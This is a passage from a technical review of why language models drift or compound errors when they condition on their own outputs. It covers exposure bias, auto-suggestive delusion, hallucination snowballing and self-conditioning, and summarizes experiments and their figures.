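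| Latent variable | What settles it | How the model should treat its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator of a story the model is inventing | The writing | Condition on them |
| Object in twenty questions, if the model chose none beforehand | The writing | Condition on them |
| Dishes at a real restaurant | The restaurant | Intervene |
| Author of an existing research paper | Events before the conversation | Intervene |
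| What the user meant by a question | The user | Intervene |
| Persona that the developer has fixed | The developer | Intervene |

In the last row, intervening means that the model should treat an out-of-character sentence as a slip and return to character. This assumes that something other than the conversation, such as training or the instructions in the context, determines the character. If nothing does, the last row is the same case as the first.

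Many sentences bear on both their author and the world. For example, suppose half of all restaurant employees are blunt and half are cautious, and cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely to be on the menu. Blunt employees name the right dish 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time. Cautious employees offer to check 80% of the time, name the right dish 18% of the time and name the wrong one 2% of the time. The model, which has not seen the menu, samples "cheeseburgers".

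If it conditions on this, its probability that the speaker is blunt rises from 50% to 83%, and its probability that cheeseburgers are on the menu rises from 50% to 90%. It should keep the first change and discard the second. A blunt speaker should stay blunt, but the menu is still a coin toss. For a persona c and a fact f that are independent at the start, the correct update on the model's own first word w is

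P(c, f | w) ∝ P(c) × P(f) × Σ<sub>f′</sub> P(w | c, f′) P(f′).

The sum averages over the possible facts, so the word counts as evidence for personas likely to have written it, but not as evidence about the facts, f. A standard language model can't simply switch to this rule, because its next-word probabilities don't separate the persona from the facts.

This mistake causes the most trouble when the persona includes knowledge. A model can make its narrator a doctor by writing like one, and the narrator must then use medical vocabulary and sound confident to stay consistent. In human text, a doctor's manner is also evidence that the stated dose is correct, but a model's writing in that manner doesn't make its dose any more likely to be correct.

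### Predicting one's own future moves badly

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, which concerns who will act next rather than who wrote the earlier words. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The failure occurs when a model predicts its later actions from the policies in its training data, although it will follow a different policy.

A three-round game illustrates this. In each round, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. A sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever comes after, and every other sequence loses.

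The model learns from players who choose at random. A random player who starts with a diamond has a 1/4 chance of playing two more, so

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

To make the model play well, its operator tells it that the game ends in a win and lets it predict the moves, a common way to get goal-directed behavior from a predictor. The model starts with a heart two thirds of the time because most winners in the data did. If it starts with a diamond, it also plays diamonds in the next two rounds, since no other continuation wins. It therefore always wins after a first diamond, but it chooses its first move as if its chance of winning from there were 25%, as it was for the random players. Overall, it wins two thirds of its games.

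The moves are a correct sample from the winning games in the data, so this is another case where exact sampling serves a user badly. Treating the first card as an intervention would not help, because the error is the assumption that random play follows. Every player in the data chooses at random, so the card gives no information about the player, and P(win | do(diamond)) is still 1/4 under that assumption.

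A few experts in the data don't necessarily fix the problem. If one player in ten always plays three diamonds and the others play at random, a first diamond comes from an expert only 18% of the time. The model then predicts a 39% chance of winning after a diamond, still below the 50% for a heart. Douglas and colleagues call the resulting behavior overly conservative, because the model avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

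| | Auto-suggestive delusion | Predictor-policy incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| What the model gets wrong | A state of the world that already exists | How it will act later |
| Example | Certainty about the prize after a random choice | Avoiding the diamond because other players would waste it |

They measure incoherence by comparing a policy with the same policy conditioned on success. They compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the two policies at each state of the game, then sum the results. The sum is zero if learning that the game will be won doesn't change any of the moves. They also prove that the sum approaches zero as the model is repeatedly retrained on its own successful games.

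### Martingale tests of language models

All of this assumes that the model's next-word probabilities behave like those of an ideal Bayesian reader. Several groups have tested this, mostly by checking a martingale property, namely that the model's forecast for the next item equals its forecast for an item further on. This should hold if the items are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. The property is stronger than one that every language model has when it samples exactly from its own probabilities, which is that the probability of a fixed future event, such as "the tenth answer is yes", is a martingale.

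Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, describe a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the result for patient 51 directly, or it could first invent results for other patients and then predict patient 51 with those in its context. The second prediction, averaged over many invented sets, should match the direct one, because invented patients add no information about the drug. If it doesn't, the model's own output has changed its prediction, which they call an introspective hallucination.

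They ran the test on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. In the simplest version, the model saw 50 zeros and ones from a biased coin and continued the series many times. They compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model that starts with no preference about the coin's bias. When the continuations were 25 values long, most models stayed within the range that the Bayesian model would produce, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Departures were more frequent at 100 values. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the setting the paper highlights, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

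Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the context, is not Bayesian. They also point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the right procedure at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Their results therefore fit a model that is nearly Bayesian most of the time but unreliable over long stretches of its own text.

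In reply, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that the violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but ask how much accuracy the models lose. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 earlier symbols and compared the next-symbol forecasts with the ideal ones, after a small adjustment to avoid zero probabilities. The loss was small, between 0.011 and 0.039 bits per prediction, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. But all 256 symbols came from an outside source, whereas in the longer runs of Falck and colleagues the model had written up to two thirds of the context itself. Accurate forecasts from outside data don't rule out drift when a model predicts from its own output.

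More recent work suggests that some of the drift stops. In *Position* (2025), networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction made forecasts that became slightly too narrow over the first few self-generated samples and then held steady. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an ordinary chat model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had it answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context, and recorded its probabilities for each option. On a commonsense question that the paper shows in detail, the average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then leveled off.

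The early drift shrank when the list started with a few answers that the model had given without seeing its other answers. Training the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones also reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues liken the drift to a warm-up period, after which the model reaches its "true" belief.

Their accuracy figures make that description hard to accept for the plain version of the procedure. On the commonsense benchmark, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when they took its answer from the repeated list without either remedy. Starting with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The model's own early answers may have misled it, or the unusual instructions, which included a sample list of letters, may have confused it. In either case, the probabilities leveled off at values that gave less accurate answers than the initial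 ones.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, studied reasoning, where a model writes out its thoughts before answering. They had another model, GPT-4o, rate how strongly the text favored a claim at successive steps, then tested whether the starting belief predicted the direction of the change, which it shouldn't for an ideal reasoner. Their score is the slope from regressing the change in belief on the starting belief. A score of 0.1 means that if one starting belief is 0.5 higher than another, it tends to rise by 0.05 more per step.

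The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, which combined six models, three kinds of instructions and three tasks: forecasting events, judging contested opinions and deciding whether to accept research papers. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for opinions. Forecasting set-ups with larger violations made less accurate predictions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

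Auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model counts its own arguments as new evidence, can't explain this result by itself. A model that conditioned on exact samples of its own arguments would score zero, for the same reason that belief in the prize game averages 1/2, so a positive score must have some further cause. A low temperature would be enough, since a temperature of 0.5 gives a slope of about 0.15 per word in the two-author example. The models may also have learned from human writing to defend whatever they said first. Or the rater may have taken a firm closing sentence for a stronger belief than a hedged opening one, even where the model's underlying probabilities hadn't changed. Random errors by the rater can't explain the result, because an opening belief that it rates too high by chance will tend to fall at the next rating, which lowers the score.

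## Exposure bias and other explanations of drift

A model's writing can get worse over a long text even if the model never mistakes itself for an informed author. The best-known explanation is exposure bias. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the term for a model that sees only existing text during training and never its own predictions. The explanation has four steps:

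1. During training, the model predicts each word of a human text from the human words before it, even after a wrong prediction. Researchers call this teacher forcing.
2. During generation, the model's own words take the place of the human ones.
3. At some point the model writes something that people would rarely write there. The context now differs from those in the training data, so the model's predictions become less reliable.
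4. Less reliable predictions produce more odd words, which make the context stranger still.

The model has had no practice continuing the kind of text it writes, and none of these steps involves a hidden fact or an inference about an author.

### How far small errors can spread

Researchers had already seen this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes a program that chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations the expert reached. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the program would make about Tε mistakes over T steps. When it acts on its own, it can make as many as T²ε, because one mistake may take it into a situation the expert never reached, where it may get every later step wrong.

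They also quote an exact formula from Kääriäinen (2006), which matches the results of a simple case. Suppose the correct text repeats one symbol, and the model has learned to copy the previous symbol. At each step, it has a 1% chance of switching from the correct symbol to a wrong one, or back. Given correct text, it makes an average of one mistake per 100 predictions. When it writes 100 symbols by itself, every symbol after a wrong switch is also wrong until it switches back, so it makes about 29 mistakes on average. Cutting the switching rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 5.

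### The first remedies

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). An expert first performs the task, and the program trains on the record. The program then performs the task while the expert notes the right action for every situation the program reaches. The program trains on these notes together with the earlier records, and the cycle repeats, so the program learns what to do in the situations its own mistakes create. Ross and colleagues proved that the total loss from mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little added loss. They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

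DAgger is hard to apply to text, because an expert would have to name the best next word after every odd beginning that a model might produce. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) avoids the need for an expert. At each word during training, the model sees either the true previous word or one from its own predictions, chosen at random. The probability of seeing the true word starts near 1 and falls as training goes on.

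Scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the correct words in a model's training input with the model's own predictions, raised image-captioning scores from 28.8 to 30.6 on BLEU-4, a standard measure of overlap with human captions. A model given only its own words as input during training scored 11.2. When Bengio and colleagues used random vocabulary words instead of the model's predictions, the score was 29.2, so part of the gain came from practice with wrong words of any kind.

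Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in this method. Each target word comes from the same position in the true sentence, regardless of what the model has written. Suppose the true sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the true sentence is "walk", so the training pushes the model to write "walk" a second time.

Ranzato and colleagues scored the model's text as a whole and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An untrained model would almost never produce a good sentence to learn from, so they started with a model trained in the usual way and gradually made it rely on its own predictions. Their method beat both ordinary training and scheduled sampling on summarization, translation and captioning. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely in post-training, so current assistants have had far more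 training on their own text than base models.

### Do the errors really accumulate?

By 2019, researchers had proposed many remedies for exposure bias, but few had measured how much harm it does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by a passage from either the real article or the model itself. The model then wrote 20 more words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written much better text after the real passage, and the advantage should have grown as the passage got longer.

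Continuations scored at most about 1% higher on automatic measures after real passages than after model-generated ones, and the gap didn't grow as the passages went from 20 to 60 words. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters scored continuations of real passages 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points higher for consistency with the earlier text. Neither gap clearly increased with length.

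Badly damaged passages did more harm. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real passage, the same kind of comparison gave a difference of 6% to 10%. But the effect faded as the model kept writing. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it stops small errors from building up.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had a small, 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia as a stand-in for an ideal writer. They measured how far the two models' next-word probabilities differed on GPT-2's own text, and how much this exceeded the difference on the ideal writer's text.

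| How the program picks words | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely word | 61% | 0.90 |
| Search for a likely sequence, keeping five candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The total error grew faster than the length of the text, which Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic growth. The worst-case T² bound allows a total of 512 times the baseline over 512 tokens, but the measured totals were 1.25 to 1.7 times the baseline. If the excess for ordinary sampling grew steadily to 39% at 512 tokens, it would be only about 5% after 60. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions.

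Some of the excess has causes other than exposure bias. Even with perfect probabilities, a model that always picks the most likely word produces unusual text, because people don't write that way. The stand-in for the ideal writer was also trained on human text, so its probabilities may be poor on unusual text. A higher temperature, which makes rare words more common, reduced the excess. This is hard to explain if rare words cause the drift. Arora and colleagues suspect that randomness keeps the model out of repetitive loops, which would make the loops a large part of the problem.

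A popular version of the accumulation argument comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token is wrong with probability e, the chance that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token text would be error-free only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula assumes independent errors, although a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can look back at everything it has written. The paper also cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall later in a text. The formula also ignores corrections, so it is of little use for predicting the accuracy of a writer who can notice and fix mistakes.

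Newer theory has weakened the claim that errors must grow with the square of the task's length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied programs that learn by maximizing the probability of the expert's actions, as language models do with words. They assumed that the program can represent the expert's behavior exactly. If the total possible reward is fixed, the amount of training data needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. They also proved that without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training, as DAgger does, has no general advantage. Longer tasks didn't hurt performance in their tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, and their simplified language experiments mostly gave the same result.

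Their results are less favorable when the expert's choices are partly random, as a human writer's are. If rewards can add up at every step, quadratic growth is then unavoidable in some tasks, but it can be avoided where mistakes are easy to recover from.

Evidence of accumulation is clearer outside ordinary text. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) compared real sequences of 500 market messages with a model's continuations. The difference was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. Further training with a second network that judged whole sequences cut the accumulated excess by 26%, while additional ordinary training didn't slow the accumulation. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) found that a model for cleaning up speech lost considerable quality when it had to build on its own audio tokens,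 although its authors accept that the effect may be small for text.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) is weaker evidence. It reports that when a small model was trained to imitate a larger one, the total difference between the models grew faster on the small model's own text than on reference text, and the gap between these totals widened with length. But the totals would move apart even if the gap per token stayed constant, so this doesn't show that errors cause more errors.

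In text generation, exposure bias appears to be real but modest under ordinary sampling, at least in the small models that He and colleagues and Arora and colleagues tested.

### What a perfect predictor would still get wrong

He and colleagues also explain why exposure bias should shrink as models improve. Ordinary training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of human texts and the distribution of texts the model would sample. If training succeeded completely, the two distributions would be identical. The model's own writing would then resemble its training data as closely as human writing does, and exposure bias would disappear. This holds only if the text is sampled at a temperature of 1 and the model writes all of it.

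Auto-suggestive delusion doesn't disappear in this way. Ortega and colleagues contrast the two problems by comparing their proposed training with DAgger, another method in which an expert responds to situations the learner created. DAgger deals with unfamiliar situations, and its advantage fades as the learner's predictions approach the expert's. The error caused by hidden facts remains no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has.

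In the game with the prize and the frog, a program that has learned the expert's records perfectly still becomes certain that its box holds the prize. Exposure bias can't be the cause, because the program has made no prediction error up to then and the same opened box appeared many times in its training data. A better model makes fewer mistakes in the symbol-copying example, but in this game no model could fit the records better.

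Exposure bias can arise one step later, if the program finds a frog and has to continue from a situation that was not in its training data. A hidden fact can therefore cause a false belief and then an unfamiliar context, and a transcript of the game would show both.

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the program can represent the expert's behavior. The expert opens the right box because of a fact that isn't in the program's input, so no rule based on that input can match the expert.

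### Esanu's argument

In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, a philosophical paper on whether language models could be "solipsistic", Esanu argues that exposure bias doesn't account for these delusions. She writes that people usually equate the two, but that exposure bias describes only a gap between training and use and doesn't explain why a model comes to treat what it has done as something it has seen. She attributes this to confounding. She also argues that training on human feedback reduces exposure bias but leaves the confounding in place, so chatbots trained this way remain vulnerable.

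The perfect predictor supports Esanu's main point, since it has confounding without exposure bias. But the symbol-copying model suffers from exposure bias although its task has no hidden fact, so confounding can't be the general explanation of exposure bias, though she sometimes suggests it is.

Esanu's main example from a real chatbot is less convincing. Asked for a reading list, ChatGPT might name Ludwig Wittgenstein as the author of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which Saul Kripke wrote. Esanu treats the theme of the list as a hidden influence on both the author and the title, but the user has stated the theme. A better candidate for the hidden fact is the book that a person writing the list would have in mind before typing an author's name. A model may sample "Wittgenstein" without having selected a book, and then have to generate a title to go with the name.

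Even on that reading, the model may just have linked two names that often occur together. Esanu does not report testing this, which could be done by having the user type "Wittgenstein" and asking the model for the title. If the model gave the same wrong answer, it would not matter that it had chosen the name itself in the original case.

Her discussion of remedies also mixes up the two problems. She describes teacher forcing as similar to counterfactual teaching, in which an expert supplies the right action after the model has acted. But teacher forcing replaces the model's word with the correct one before the next prediction, so the model never continues from its own choice. He et al. identify teacher forcing as the supposed source of exposure bias. She also says that both methods need a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, but Ortega et al. say that counterfactual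 teaching could train a single sequence predictor without a separate memory.

### Long contexts, repetition and fading instructions

Three other mechanisms could make a model drift even if it draws no conclusions about the author of its text.

**Longer contexts.** As a conversation grows, the model has to find the relevant facts among more tokens. It may miss them or combine them wrongly, even if everything in the context is true. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. The model received a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, it got one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

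To isolate the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues filled the history with correct answers. Accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. When they put wrong answers into the history, accuracy fell even in these large models, so length can't fully explain the results.

Another explanation of drift is that models copy repeated patterns. In human text, a phrase that has already appeared twice in the same setting is likely to appear again, as in lists, forms and song lyrics. A model can use this regularity by finding where the current words occurred before and raising the probability of whatever followed them. Each repetition then makes the next one more likely. When GPT-2 always picked the most likely word, it produced a passage that kept repeating that the British and the Americans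 had broken a blockade on December 23.

Copying also offers a simple explanation of the fast-food conversation. The question about the menu came up three times. "Cheeseburgers" had followed it once before the second time and twice before the third, while each correction was followed by "tacos". A model that repeats what followed earlier messages of the same kind would relapse exactly as the AI does, without any belief about the restaurant. It would be just as likely to relapse if someone else had written the earlier answers.

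Models show similar habits when the examples in a prompt come from the user. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models favored answers that were common or recent among those examples.

**Fading instructions.** A chatbot's context starts with instructions called the system prompt. A transformer combines information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to one. If the weights were equal, a system prompt of 200 tokens would get half the total weight in a context of 400 tokens but only 1% in a context of 20,000. The chatbot would then gradually return to its default behavior, whatever the conversation was about.

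Real models don't spread their attention evenly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites research in which models gave the most attention to the beginning and end of their input, which would partly protect a system prompt from fading. If fading is the cause of drift, repeating the instructions near the end of the context should restore the intended behavior.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The table compares what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of drift, assuming that the model can't distinguish its own text from other text. "Outside text" means human writing that is as accurate, long and repetitive as the text it replaces.

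The column on the hidden fact needs some care, because putting the menu in the context would improve a model's answers about the menu under almost any explanation. It is more informative to measure how much the model's earlier answers still influence its next one once the menu is there. This influence should disappear if the drift is an auto-suggestive delusion, but some of it should remain if the model is copying.

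| Explanation | The model grows | Outside text replaces the model's own | The context reveals the hidden fact | The earlier text is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-suggestive delusion | The error remains | No change, because the model trusts both equally | The error disappears | The belief is right by luck, and the model is still too confident |
| Exposure bias | Drift shrinks as predictions improve | Drift shrinks, because human text is more familiar | Little change | Drift shrinks, but correct text can still be unusual |
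| Longer contexts | Drift shrinks, as Sinha and colleagues found | No change | Little change | Accuracy still falls with length |
| Copying repeated patterns | No clear prediction | No change | The pull of earlier answers remains | The model repeats correct answers, even when the question calls for a new one |
| Fading instructions | No clear prediction | No change | Little change | The instructions still lose influence |

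## How earlier errors raise the rate of later ones

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what ChatGPT and GPT-4 write after giving a wrong answer. They asked each model 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a list of flights connects two cities, and whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college. A transformer does limited computation for each token, and the researchers expected this to be too little to answer such questions with the first word. Both models still began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%.

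Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a new session it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Averaged over the three tasks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications in a new session, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% for prime numbers to 97% for flights. Rejecting a false claim always meant answering "no", so a model that answers "no" too often would also score well.

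When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, the error rates fell to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, and 55 of them contained a claim that it rejected when asked separately.

### What a model might infer from its own mistake

Zhang and colleagues think that the models invent justifications to stay consistent with their first word. They also describe the effect as a likely result of exposure bias, but that explanation fits less well because the context is familiar. A wrong "No" looks exactly like a right one, and people often follow "No, it is not prime" with a factorization.

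An error that follows an error could reflect at least three different influences, and they predict different kinds of later errors:

| Influence of the earlier error | Later errors should |
|---|---|
| The model takes a false statement to be true | Repeat the statement or build on it |
| The model infers that the author is careless | Occur anywhere, including in unrelated steps |
| The model favors text that agrees with what it has already written | Support the earlier answer, even if the model could tell that it is false |

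In an auto-suggestive delusion, a model believes a false statement because it treats its own output as evidence. For example, someone who writes that a number is not prime usually knows a factor, so a model that answers "No" when asked whether a number is prime, and then conditions on that answer, will expect a factor to exist. Zhang and colleagues' new sessions can't show whether the model believed its answer or only preferred to stay consistent with it, because the "No" was not in the new context and any belief it had created would have been absent as well.

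A model can also condition on earlier errors as evidence that the writer is careless, rather than as evidence about the subject. Suppose that half of all bookkeepers get 1% of their sums wrong and the other half get 20% wrong. A reader who has seen ten correct sums from one bookkeeper should put the chance of an error in the next sum at about 3%. If two of the ten were wrong, the chance is about 20%. A model that predicts text this way will make more errors after it has already made some, even if it could do the sums correctly.

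### A running sum with errors in its history

The running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models treat earlier errors as evidence of a careless author. In each turn, the model looks up a word's value, adds it to a total, and must reply with only the new total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

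A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, because 0.955<sup>15</sup> is about one half. But the accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by the change from the model's previous total, right or wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. If the model had written 50 when the true total was 57, and the next word was worth 8, then 58 counted as correct.

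Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many of these were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. Even Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which had performed well with long histories of correct answers, became less accurate as the error rate rose. They suggest that larger models are better at continuing patterns in the context, including patterns of mistakes.

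The histories were equally long, so the errors themselves raised the later error rate. Belief in a false total can't explain this, since a model that treated the wrong total as correct and added the next value correctly would score perfectly. It fits better that the model infers a careless author from the errors and continues the text accordingly. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, describing a drift toward a personality that makes errors. Alternatively, the model may become unsure of the task, because a history full of wrong sums is also a set of examples in which the answer is not the sum.

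The injected errors appeared in the assistant's turns, but the model hadn't generated them. The experiment therefore measures how a model responds to errors presented as its own. It doesn't measure how much of the decline in a normal run comes from errors the model actually made, and artificial errors may be more unusual than natural ones.

Sinha and colleagues also searched records of AI agents that had failed at more realistic tasks for cases where the agent repeated a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its earlier outputs. By their estimate, these cases made up about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These figures are less informative than the running-sum results because an agent may also repeat a mistake when the task is too hard for it.

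### Why thinking models seemed immune

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in the thinking models they tested, which write out their reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Ordinary step-by-step prompting didn't prevent self-conditioning in Gemma3 models, which still did worse when their history contained faulty worked examples.

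Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught thinking models to pursue the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found that it did not refer to the earlier answers. If this is typical, the models simply didn't use the misleading evidence and had not learned to discount it.

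A test in which the model has to read the mistakes gave a different result. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem with a wrong draft solution and told them to check the draft before solving the problem. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, from the family that had seemed immune, fell from 65% to 41% on ten competition problems and from 78% to 43% on 653 arithmetic puzzles. Stronger models lost much less, though on a different set of 13 competition problems. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%.

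Models shown a wrong draft still did worse when they were told it was wrong. In puzzles that ask the player to make 24 from four numbers, solutions written after seeing a draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without one. The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task, so some models may have received their own work. But models that had written none of the drafts also did worse, so a bias toward a model's own text is unlikely to be the main cause. Belief in the draft's answer is also an unlikely cause when the prompt says the draft is wrong. I think copying is the best explanation, since a model can reuse a solution's steps even if it disbelieves the solution.

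As another remedy, Sinha and colleagues told the models to check their previous total at every turn. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context, and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The other remedy was a sliding window, which removes all but the most recent turns from the context. The fewer turns the window kept, the longer Gemma3 12B stayed accurate. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total and the list of values. But a smaller window also shortens the context, which helps most models whether or not the removed turns contained errors. Hiding or replacing only the model's replies would be a cleaner test of whether earlier errors cause later ones.

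### Repeated answers and persistent counts

Repeating the same question, instead of asking for a new answer at every turn as the running sum does, can show whether a model repeats a particular error. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models on science questions with four options. The history showed the assistant answering the same question several times with the same wrong option, chosen at random. After ten repetitions, that option made up between 75% and 99% of each model's wrong answers. It should have made up about a third if the models had only made more errors without favoring any wrong option.

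This could be belief in the false answer, but it could also be copying, because the question and answer appeared ten times in the same form. The researchers chose the option at random, so the result does show that the error need not be one the model was likely to make.

If models mainly tended to agree with themselves, an answer should influence them more when it appears in the assistant's turn than when it comes from a user. Nam and colleagues tested this in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with mixed results. On controversial claims, models abandoned their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it came from the user. In programming, five wrong answers in the assistant's turns lowered accuracy by an average of 36%, while a single wrong suggestion from the user lowered it by 45%. A tendency to agree with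 users may account for part of the 45% drop.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of a single earlier word. He fixed a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, as either "Yes" or "No", and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about chess. The two conversations differed in only one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer. The effect appeared in all 22 open models he tested.

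The effect depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity, a pattern that differs after "Yes" and after "No" and is shared across topics. Suppressing this direction left at most 17% of the effect in every model, while suppressing a random direction left at least 75% in the models trained as assistants. The same direction worked for games, foods, animals and social groups, which suggests a general record of having said yes more than separate beliefs about each subject.

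Armstrong's result also shows why it is hard to call such an effect an error. In his main set-up, the model played an adult answering an opinion survey. A person's opinion on one question is good evidence about their other opinions, so letting the first answer influence the second is part of playing the role well. The same influence would be harmful if the questions were factual and the first answer was a guess.

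Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured errors on several parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records with its earlier answers kept in the context. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. Over 20 runs, the error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model never miscounted, and its errors in handling the current record did not clearly rise.

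Some of this rise happened without any earlier errors. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the run, the model made 3 duplicate errors in 2,682 steps in the first half and 5 in 385 in the second. That is too few errors for a firm estimate, and the later steps included harder cases, such as codes the model had last seen 300 records earlier. But the result shows that a rising error rate in a long run is not by itself evidence of self-conditioning.

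Serval then added 10 to a single count in the model's history, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept adding one correctly, but to the wrong number, so it made no further errors by the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used. This result is expected if the model accepts a false number without concluding that the author is careless, since one slip in a hundred steps is little evidence of carelessness. A model that simply added one to the last number would produce the same result.

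The context contained all the records needed to find the correct count, but counting more than a hundred records is difficult without intermediate steps, so the previous line was the easiest evidence to use. When Serval put the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps.

A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval put irrelevant text before each message, which made the count go wrong in most runs. Serval then gave one correct reminder after the first mistake. Of 15 runs, 5 never returned to the correct count, and 4 returned to it for at least five steps but later went wrong again. The relapses resemble the fast-food conversation, in which the AI accepts a correction and then goes back to cheeseburgers, but in this experiment the irrelevant text continued after the correction and could have caused new mistakes by itself.

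### Errors that models ignore or correct

One wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step and had the model continue from there. The model reached the correct answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, openly corrected the error in 27% and gave a wrong answer in 28%. A judge model classified these outcomes, and a simpler rule-based classification put the share of wrong answers at 43%.

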